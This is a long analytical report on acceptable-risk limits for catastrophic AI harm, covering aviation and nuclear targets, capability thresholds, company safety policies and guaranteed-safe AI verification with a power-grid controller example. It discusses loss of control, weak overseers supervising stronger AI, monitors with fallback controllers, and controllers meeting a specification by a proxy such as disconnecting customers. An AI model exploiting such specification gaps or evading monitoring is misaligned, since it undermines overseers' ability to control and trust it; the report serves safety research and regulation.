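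These calculations all need value judgements as inputs, and public deliberation is one way to obtain them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, consulted the public on its safety goals in the 1980s. People without technical training can reasonably judge whether a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once is worse than 100,000 separate deaths. They can also reasonably judge whether some groups deserve extra protection, as in the stricter US limits for oil and gas facilities near schools and hospitals. It is less clear that anyone, trained or not, has a considered preference between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of disaster.

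### The aviation and nuclear targets

The best-known number comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft. It defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that causes multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have an average probability "on the order of" one in a billion or less per flight hour. For "hazardous" failures, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, the figure is one in 10 million.

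Besides a probability limit, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. It regards a purely quantitative analysis as generally insufficient because both the methods and the data are uncertain.

Regulators originally derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from past accident rates. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, so all systems together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this allowance equally among them.

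An NRC (1997) staff paper proposed judging changes to existing plants against figures of one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for damage to the reactor core and one in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release of radioactive material. Both are subsidiary objectives that stand in for the commission's public health goals. The commission had also suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for large releases, which NRC staff found stricter than the health goals.

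American nuclear regulators treat these figures with some caution. According to an NRC policy paper, the safety goals are for general use, not for decisions on particular licences. One of the commission's advisers recalled at an NRC meeting that the commission had also rejected the advisers' proposal to make the core damage figure a fundamental goal.

Neither target suits extinction, because both allow accidents to keep happening somewhere. If 400 reactors each just met the core damage target, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years. An aircraft fleet flying 100 million hours a year could lose ten aircraft a year to system failures and still match the old total of one per 10 million flight hours. Investigators study each loss, and regulators tighten the rules. Core damage also leaves time and barriers before the public is harmed, whereas extinction is itself the final harm.

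The aviation figure also looks stricter than it would be for AI because it is an hourly rate. If a thousand AI systems ran continuously, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing extinction, and failed independently, the chance of extinction within a century would be 58%.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify and bound how their machines fail. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, and nobody can yet list their failures in the same way. Applying aviation's acceptable failure probability to AI without comparable knowledge of failures would adopt only the least important part of the aviation standard.

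### Russell's limit and the Compton constant

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for proof that AI companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". Loss of control would not necessarily end in extinction. If it did, the expected toll at Russell's limit would be 80 deaths a year, based on a world population of about 8 billion.

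The figure is less conventional than the comparison with reactors suggests. It is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's core damage figure and 100 times stricter than the suggested limit on large releases. A much larger harm warrants a stricter limit, but the reactor analogy doesn't explain why the factor should be 100 rather than 10,000.

The physicist Max Tegmark, with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni, wants AI developers to calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI. They call this probability the "Compton constant", an idea Tegmark takes from the first atomic bomb. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), examines whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In its four simulated games, overseers succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger on a scale like the one for rating chess players. Tegmark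 told *The Guardian* in May 2025 that his own estimate of the Compton constant was 90%. The games are very different from a contest for control of the Earth, so his estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how developers would use oversight.

The name refers to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's work in Chicago. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Some retellings change the threshold to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

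The physicists' own work doesn't suggest that they calculated such a probability. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that burning nitrogen would lose more energy than it released, even under assumptions that favoured ignition, but it still recommended further study. Hans Bethe, who had checked the problem in 1942, later wrote that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability.

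Their reasoning was closer to a worst-case guarantee that depended on the physics being right. If Buck reported Compton correctly, three in a million was Compton's personal risk threshold, which he applied on behalf of everyone alive. Tegmark's constant is an estimate of risk, so it would still have to be compared with a threshold.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

AI companies already use capability thresholds, levels of ability above which a model needs extra safeguards. Evaluators can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues propose combining capability thresholds with thresholds for acceptable risk.

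1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, stated as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test new models for that ability, and require those safeguards once a model has it.

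Suppose the regulator limits the probability of a grid blackout to one in a million per year. Under the risk model, a controller able to override the manual breakers would cause a blackout with probability five in a million per year, or 0.5 in a million if an independent cut-off stops nine out of ten such failures. The regulator can then use the ability to override the breakers as the capability threshold and require the cut-off as a safeguard. Inspectors can test for both without measuring the frequency of a one-in-a-million event.

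The method also lets a regulator hold different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to the same standard. It stops a company from waiting until it has seen the estimate to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it lets companies choose the cheapest safeguards that work. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have tended to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm is, which may make some capability thresholds too strict.

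The main objection is that the estimates are still very unreliable. A company that needs a low estimate can also get one by choosing favorable assumptions. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps on the path to harm, so that none of them controls the final figure. Regulators can also check the estimates or make their own. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it lets a company exceed its risk threshold and go ahead anyway, citing doubts about the estimate.

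### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out much of this plan. They wanted a common minimum standard that outsiders could use to compare companies. For each route to harm, such as phishing or ransomware, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

and count only the harm that AI adds. They then multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through an online interface, 2 if anyone can download it, and almost 0 if it never leaves the company.

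Their cyber calibration starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten routes and estimate how much a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. In tests, that model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. For phishing, they assume that AI adds 20% to a baseline of 80 million attempts a year and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, costing $10,000 each, which adds $19.2 billion a year. The added cost across all ten routes is $67.9 billion a year.

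For comparison, California's AI safety law uses a figure of $1 billion. To stay below that amount, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

Anterola and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration. They chose most of the inputs by judgement, left out the ways AI helps defenders, and compared a yearly total with a legal figure for a single incident. For attacks on large companies, they used the simulation's 60% chance of success, but multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives 8.4%.

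The total also depends little on the ability that the simulation tests. By the same arithmetic, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Much weaker models would therefore have exceeded a $1 billion limit, so the limit cannot be used to decide where the capability threshold belongs. Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed trigger differently. It applies once a model completes the simulated attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, which no model before 2026 had done, and they would keep it even if the dollar figures changed.

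A regulator who looks only at total expected harm can also miss rare disasters. In the calibration, whose inputs are guesses, AI adds 1.2 attempted attacks on critical infrastructure a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success and $3 billion in damage if it succeeds. This adds about $7 million a year to expected harm, a negligible part of the total. Yet the same inputs imply a 0.24% chance per year of an additional successful attack, 2,400 times the probability on the grid certificate.

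For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number. They split an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. AI already helps a great deal with the early, information-heavy stages, but its effect on the stages that need materials and laboratory skill is uncertain. In Anthropic's trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Evaluators judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise.

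A more serious problem is that all three terms of the formula lack data for sophisticated biological attacks. The number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a full attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. Cybercrime analysts can correct a bad estimate when breach reports come in, but analysts of biological attacks have only expert judgement and no record of outcomes to check it against. The formula therefore works better for frequent, recoverable harms than for the catastrophes that most need a threshold.

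For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on the rate of progress instead of a probability. The trigger is met when a company's models improve at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend.

### What companies and laws use instead

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most chose capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level includes models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Magic, a company that develops AI for coding, comes closer to a probability without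 giving a number. One of its criteria is that a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure".

Differences in policy wording have practical effects. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

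*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from other high-risk industries, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which would ideally state a maximum probability and severity of harm. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The scores reflect published commitments, so a company might have stricter internal limits, but outsiders could not hold it to them.

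Several companies also judge their models by marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to existing risk. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which happen without AI, as long as the company states the increase in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline is hard to choose. If it includes competitors' models, and each new model may add one in a million to the yearly risk, a hundred releases can raise the risk to one in 10,000 without any company breaking its rule. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, the baseline without AI is zero, so marginal risk equals total risk.

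The law has not set an acceptable probability. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for accepting systemic risks, including measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and must allow a safety margin. They may also use risk estimates, but the Code sets no maximum probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

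California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a powerful model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets a minimum harm but gives no probability, and it puts an accident with 51 deaths in the same category as extinction. Companies must publish their safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for violating them, so a company with a vague framework has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

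### Dividing one limit

Even if society agreed on an acceptable probability, a developer would still not know its own limit, because many systems share the risk. Suppose a government caps the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and ten developers each run 100 systems that take one action per second. If the allowed risk is divided equally, the limits are as follows.

| Level | Share of a 1 in a million limit | Share of Russell's 1 in 100 million limit |
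|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, per year | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| One developer, per year | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One system, per year | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| One action | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Under this division, the failure probability allowed by the grid controller's certificate equals society's entire allowance, which is a thousand times the share for a single system.

The division is safe because the probability that at least one system fails is never greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. But the division may be too strict. If all 1,000 systems share one flaw and would only fail together, each could have a risk of one in a million without raising the total above one in a million. A regulator could then allow each system more risk, but only with good evidence about how the systems fail.

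Equal shares are also hard to defend. A controller that prevents deadly power cuts has a better claim to part of the allowance than a system that writes advertisements, and the government needs to keep some of it in reserve for new developers and for dangers nobody has thought of. The limits must also change when the categories do. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but operators could now accept more of one danger in exchange for less of another.

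The shares for single actions are too small to serve as separate targets. A regulator would do better to set limits for whole systems and developers and let engineers work out what each action requires.

### Who has the standing to decide

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because companies gain from taking risks that fall largely on other people. This is a strong reason not to let developers choose the limit, but regulators depend on developers for much of the evidence. It therefore helps to separate choosing the limit from estimating the risk. After consulting the public, an elected body could decide how much risk the public should bear. A technical agency could divide that limit among developers, and independent assessors could check whether each system stays within its share. Developers would still choose the safeguards.

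One country could run this process for a power grid, since most of the people at risk live there and can vote. Extinction would kill people everywhere, and no single country's voters include most of them. If ten governments each allowed their own developers a risk of one in a million per year, the whole world could face up to ten in a million a year, and people in every other country would have had no say. At Seoul, governments said they intended to identify common thresholds for severe risks, but by January 2026 Jackson and colleagues could find no authoritative, universally accepted set.

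## How guaranteed-safe AI would produce a risk bound

Once a government has limited the risk of a grid blackout to one in a million per year, someone has to show that the controller stays below that limit. They can't observe the controller for a million years, so they have to calculate the risk from a description of the grid, much as engineers calculate the load a bridge will bear before it opens.

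Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of methods that would produce a risk bound for AI systems. The methods combine a mathematical world model, a safety specification (a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or how improbable they must be) and a verifier that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model.

### The three components

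The world model for the grid would cover power lines, breakers, weather, demand and the people who use or run the network. It has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possible outcomes rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would offer if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have audited every part of the model. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

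A model of one system can mix these levels. Engineers might model an electrical transformer at level 4, but nobody could model electric car owners that way. For human behaviour, the framework allows a model to list what people might do without attaching probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for each possibility. This is the same robust approach to Knightian uncertainty as in the example of the unweighed car.

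Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. Near the bottom, human judges rely on intuition, or a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. At the top, the specification captures everything people might want in every situation. "No nationwide blackout" is closer to level 3, a hand-written rule about one limited property. Even a limited rule can go wrong if it relies on a proxy. For example, a controller designed only to keep the grid's frequency steady could do so by disconnecting most customers.

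The formal definition in the paper's appendix puts these pieces together as follows.

- A policy π, here the controller, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set has only one member, the probabilities are known.
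- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values, such as an interval.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within a permissible set. For the grid, ψ could be the highest probability of a blackout within a year under any distribution the model allows, and the permissible set would run from zero to one in a million. The controller passes if the verifier returns an interval from zero to 0.4 in a million, but fails if the interval runs from zero to 30 in a million, even if its true risk is one in a billion.

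The verifier may also run indefinitely and keep improving its answer. The interval should then shrink over time. (The condition printed in the appendix has the inclusion the other way round, so that the interval would grow, which is presumably a slip.)

### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
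| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Uses the system's responses to generate harder tests |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to find untested behaviour |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but searches the most worrying areas first |
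| 8 | Also provides a formula for how much it has covered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound that the true probability never exceeds |
| 10 | Gives such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The methods up to level 5 can find faults but don't quantify the faults they miss. Levels 6 and 7 offer an asymptotic guarantee, meaning the estimate approaches the right answer as computing time grows. Suppose the controller's true risk in the world model is one in 10,000 per year. A verifier that simulates random years will eventually produce an estimate close to that figure. After 1,000 simulated years, however, there is a 90% chance that no blackout has occurred and the estimate is still zero. The guarantee doesn't show how far off the estimate is at that point.

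A level 8 verifier comes with a limit on the remaining error. If it has examined runs with a total probability of 99.99% and found no blackout, the unexamined runs add a risk of at most one in 10,000. To certify one in a million, it must reach 99.9999%. Dalrymple and colleagues describe coverage as a share of the system's possible states, but to bound the risk, the analyst has to weight the states by probability, because a verifier could cover nearly all possible states and still miss some that occur every winter. If the method relies on random sampling, its bound also comes with a confidence level. For example, three million simulated years without a blackout support a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence.

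At level 9, the bound is deduced, so it needs no confidence level. If the world model is right, the true probability cannot be higher than the bound. Such a bound is called sound, but it can still be useless, since 1 is a sound upper bound on any probability. A proof that the controller never fails also belongs at level 9, because it gives a bound of zero.

Level 10 adds less than it seems to, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof of any length, and people who trust that checker don't need to read the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues regard levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees.

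### A certificate for a random system

A level 9 verifier needs to bound the risk over countless possible years without examining each one. One method is to give every state of the system a danger score. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called a reach-avoid supermartingale, which certifies that a system will probably reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. For the grid, the unsafe states are blackouts, and the target could be the end of the certified year, if each state includes the date.

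For a limit of one in a million, the score has to meet four conditions.

1. It is never negative.
2. It is at most 1 in every state in which the system may start.
3. It is at least 1,000,000 in every blackout state. (The general formula is 1/(1 − p), where p is the required probability of success.)
4. From every state outside the target with a score of up to 1,000,000, the next step lowers the score on average by at least some fixed amount.

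The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow, and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $1 million is at most one in a million. If it were higher, a plan to stop at $1 million would be worth more than $1 on average, and losing games can't produce that. In general, for a score of this kind,

Pr(the score ever reaches λ) ≤ starting score / λ

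The fixed average decrease in the fourth condition also stops the system from wandering forever without reaching either the target or the danger level.

This makes the problem much smaller, because the conditions involve only single states and single steps. There are still infinitely many states, so Žikelić and colleagues check a mesh of points. They train one neural network as the controller and another as the score, then test a slightly stricter version of the fourth condition at each point. Since the system and both networks can change only at a limited rate between neighbouring points, passing the stricter test at every mesh point guarantees the original condition everywhere. If a point fails, they use it as a counterexample in further training.

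The highest success probabilities the method could verify on three small control tasks were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding collisions. The corresponding failure bounds of 6.7% to 9.6% are tens of thousands of times too high for the grid certificate, though the controllers may be safer than their bounds. Larger systems also need far more mesh points. At 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with ten needs 10²⁰, and a national grid has thousands of variables.

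In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with poorly trained controllers. All three attempts to certify them unchanged failed, but the method certified two of them, at 96.7% and 80.9%, when it could change the controller along with the score. It may therefore be much easier to build a verifiable controller than to verify an existing one.

### The gatekeeper workflow

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to make such methods work for large systems. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI system act only within agreed limits, and listed grid balancing as a possible demonstration. The workflow for the grid controller would be roughly as follows.

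1. AI models help engineers write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. A training process then adapts a powerful AI model into a proposed controller that is easy to verify.
2. Another AI model searches for a proof that, in the world model, the controller causes a blackout with probability at most one in a million per year. The proof, in a form a machine can check, is the certificate. It could use a danger score or any other valid argument.
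3. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. If the proof fails, the errors or counterexamples go back to the AI models for another attempt.
4. If the proof passes, representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy the controller.
5. While the controller runs, monitoring software compares incoming data with the world model and looks for situations that the proof did not allow for.
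6. If the data and the model disagree, a backup controller takes over. It performs less well, but its guarantees hold in a wider range of situations.

Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because a false proof won't pass the third step. Dalrymple was more flexible about the kind of guarantee. His programme aimed for levels 7 to 9, so it would have accepted some estimates that are correct only asymptotically, if the method also searched for worst cases.

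Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal, so the verifier doesn't have to consider as much of the future. Each period then needs a smaller risk bound. For example, to keep the yearly risk within one in a million with daily renewals, each day's risk could be no more than about 2.7 in a billion.

Switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe, and the same is true of a power grid. A backup has to take over, so the certificate must cover the main controller, the monitor, the backup and the handover between them. A monitor that takes a minute to detect a failure provides no protection if the failure can spread across the grid in ten seconds.

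### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the controller harms someone who, with the same weather and luck, would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A limit on all blackouts would instead hold the controller responsible for blackouts caused by storms it had no way to withstand.

Suppose that in one year out of 10,000, a storm arrives that would black out the country if the controller did nothing. The controller prevents the blackout in 99 out of 100 such storms. But in one year out of two million, it causes a blackout that would not have happened otherwise. The total risk of a blackout is 1.5 in a million per year, which is too high for an absolute limit of one in a million. If the limit instead applies to risk relative to doing nothing, only the blackouts the controller causes count. That risk is 0.5 in a million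 per year, so the controller passes.

A controller that never does anything satisfies the relative limit because it counts as causing no harm, yet it leaves the country with a yearly risk of one in 10,000. The specification therefore also needs a minimum standard of performance and a definition of "doing nothing". If doing nothing means freezing every setting, supply will soon stop matching demand and the grid will fail, so almost any controller looks good by comparison. A comparison with the human operators would be more demanding.

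The framework's appendix defines harm more generally. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better one. Somebody still has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the definition would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

### Provably compliant systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proof that certain things cannot happen at all. They propose "provably compliant systems", which are hardware, software or social systems that provably meet a formal specification. Programs would carry proofs of their compliance, and chips would run only programs that had them. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would check for a proof before acting. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

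They expect that most of these systems will not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software extracted an algorithm for addition from a trained network, translated it into Python and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. In the same talk, he proposes a law banning artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that lacks at least "quantitative safety bounds", a less strict requirement than absolute proof.

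Absolute proofs are most plausible when the claim is about software alone. Programmers have proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues also see opportunities to prove that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials and that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. For the grid, programmers might prove that the controller never sends a command to open more than two major lines at once. That proof would not guarantee that the lines stay up, which depends on wind, trees and metal. Even a proof about software assumes that the hardware works, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

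*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the gap between verifying software and guaranteeing a physical outcome. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80% of it.

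### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics believe that guaranteed-safe AI is mathematically impossible. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. So no safety checker can give the right answer about every AI system.

The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program is safe. It also allows a checker that never approves an unsafe program but sometimes returns "don't know". In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers a similar objection by saying that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. The second experiment by Žikelić and colleagues supports him on a small scale. But a regulator who insists on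 proof will reject some safe controllers.

The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, so it does not cover a controller with a fixed amount of memory. In principle, a verifier could examine every state of such a controller. The practical obstacles are the number of states, which may be far too large for any computer to check, and the difficulty of modeling everything outside the computer.

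*On Controllability of AI* (2020) is more pessimistic and argues that even if somebody built a safe AI system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Goertzel's objection is to the world model, and Rice's theorem does not strengthen it.

### Guarantees short of certainty

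Dickson also questions whether a probability bound would be worth having. He finds an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous pathogen 30% of the time, or even 1%, much less interesting than a guarantee that it never does. He understood supporters of guaranteed safe AI to be promising failure rates of effectively zero.

The computer scientist Agustín Martinez Suñé replied that this was neither accurate nor fair. He wrote that the specification can include a probability, and that the aim is a quantifiable bound on failure, which need not be zero. A verifier that computes the bound by a method with a known rate of convergence would also qualify. He added that even if the most ambitious version proves impossible, researchers can use it as a standard for judging current methods.

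Dickson granted that the framework discusses probabilities, but argued that the results people care about would still need certainty or near-certainty, because human attackers and hostile AI systems will look for any weakness and a single failure may be enough. He asked for an example of an interesting guarantee well short of 100%. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take almost as much modelling as one near 100%.

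Martinez Suñé describes the framework correctly. Dickson's DNA machine example is still strong, because an attacker with a 1% chance on each attempt can keep trying until one succeeds.

But a weak guarantee can be valuable as one layer of protection. A grid controller with a proven risk of one in 100,000 per year would meet the limit of one in a million if an independent emergency cut-off provably stopped nine out of ten of its failures. This answers Dickson's request for an example, but only for accidents, because a saboteur would attack when the cut-off was not working.

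Dickson's point about modelling is partly right. A danger score has to meet the same four conditions whether the limit is 50% or one in a million, and both limits need a world model. But an analyst can leave more out of the model when the limit is looser. To prove a risk below one in 1,000, an analyst can assume that every once-in-10,000-years storm causes a blackout, without modelling its effect on the grid. That assumption can't be used to prove a risk below one in a million, because the storms themselves are more likely than that.

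In another online discussion, Dalrymple said he believes a verifier can find sound bounds in finite time even for systems with infinitely many possible states, but accepted that the bounds may be too loose to justify confidence in the system. In that case, he said, the system would stay contained, and the result would be a failure rather than sudden, uncontrolled growth in the AI's ability.

This makes a loose bound safer than a false one, as long as people do refuse to deploy the system. A company that has spent billions on a controller may argue for a weaker limit. Refusal also means keeping the human operators, even if their risk of one in 10,000 per year is far above the controller's true risk.

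### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's original plan depended on persuading governments and companies as well as on mathematics. Dalrymple hoped scientists worldwide would agree that, within 15 years, systems with quantitative guarantees could protect humanity from rogue AI well enough to make superhuman AI safe to use. In the meantime, those systems would have to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He argued that under those conditions, it could be rational for AI competitors to agree to this slower path.

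By late 2025, ARIA had cancelled the main phase of its machine-learning work, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme planned to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA would instead build better tools for those models to use. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections in critical infrastructure, including power grids.

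Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis published in May 2026, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. HACMS, a US military research programme, was a good precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

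The new programme would help the grid operator keep intruders out well before it could certify how an AI controller behaves in a storm, because certified control of energy systems is a later goal. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. That seems right for the grid, at least, because even a perfect firewall wouldn't stop a controller inside it from making a disastrous decision.

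### Cheaper proofs, uncertain premises

The change of plan relied on AI getting better at finding proofs, and it has. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the best system in 2022 could prove 82.6% of a library of theorems that people had already proved. Hubert and colleagues report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof later solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model released in April 2025 that anyone can download, also writes proofs in Lean and breaks hard theorems into smaller goals to prove separately.

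Both systems start from an exact formal statement of what they have to prove, and for the Olympiad problems people wrote those statements by hand. No such statement exists for the grid, so somebody has to decide what counts as a blackout, which storms to include, and how operators might behave, and write all of it in a formal language. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust in the results will depend increasingly on these specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit them with particular care.

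A small mistake in the specification can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose the specification forbids a national blackout but defines it as a loss of power in every region. A controller could leave one island with electricity and cut off the rest of the country without violating the specification. The proof checker would accept the certificate, because the proof would be correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with this part of the work by proposing specifications, criticizing them, and generating cases in which two candidates disagree. Such a case might alert the engineers to the lit island, and they could then correct the definition. This method is harder to use on the world model, because two models can agree and both be wrong about the grid. Dickson predicted in 2024 that advances in AI would not greatly improve formal models of the physical world until it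 was too late. Progress on mathematical problems doesn't settle that question, because they don't require a model of anything physical.

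## Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior

Engineers who cannot agree on one model of the grid could keep many models and weight each one according to the data. A guardrail, a program that checks every action before the controller takes it, would then block any action that is too dangerous under at least one still-plausible model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out when such a check gives a true upper bound on the probability of harm.

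The proposal's introductory example is a committee of wise people whose theories about the world fit the available evidence equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, the wrong estimates can outweigh the correct one. If it adopts the highest estimate, the result can't be lower than the correct one. Real theories are not equally plausible, though, and somebody can always invent a theory on which any action ends in disaster. The method therefore needs a rule that drops far-fetched theories but is very unlikely to drop the true one.

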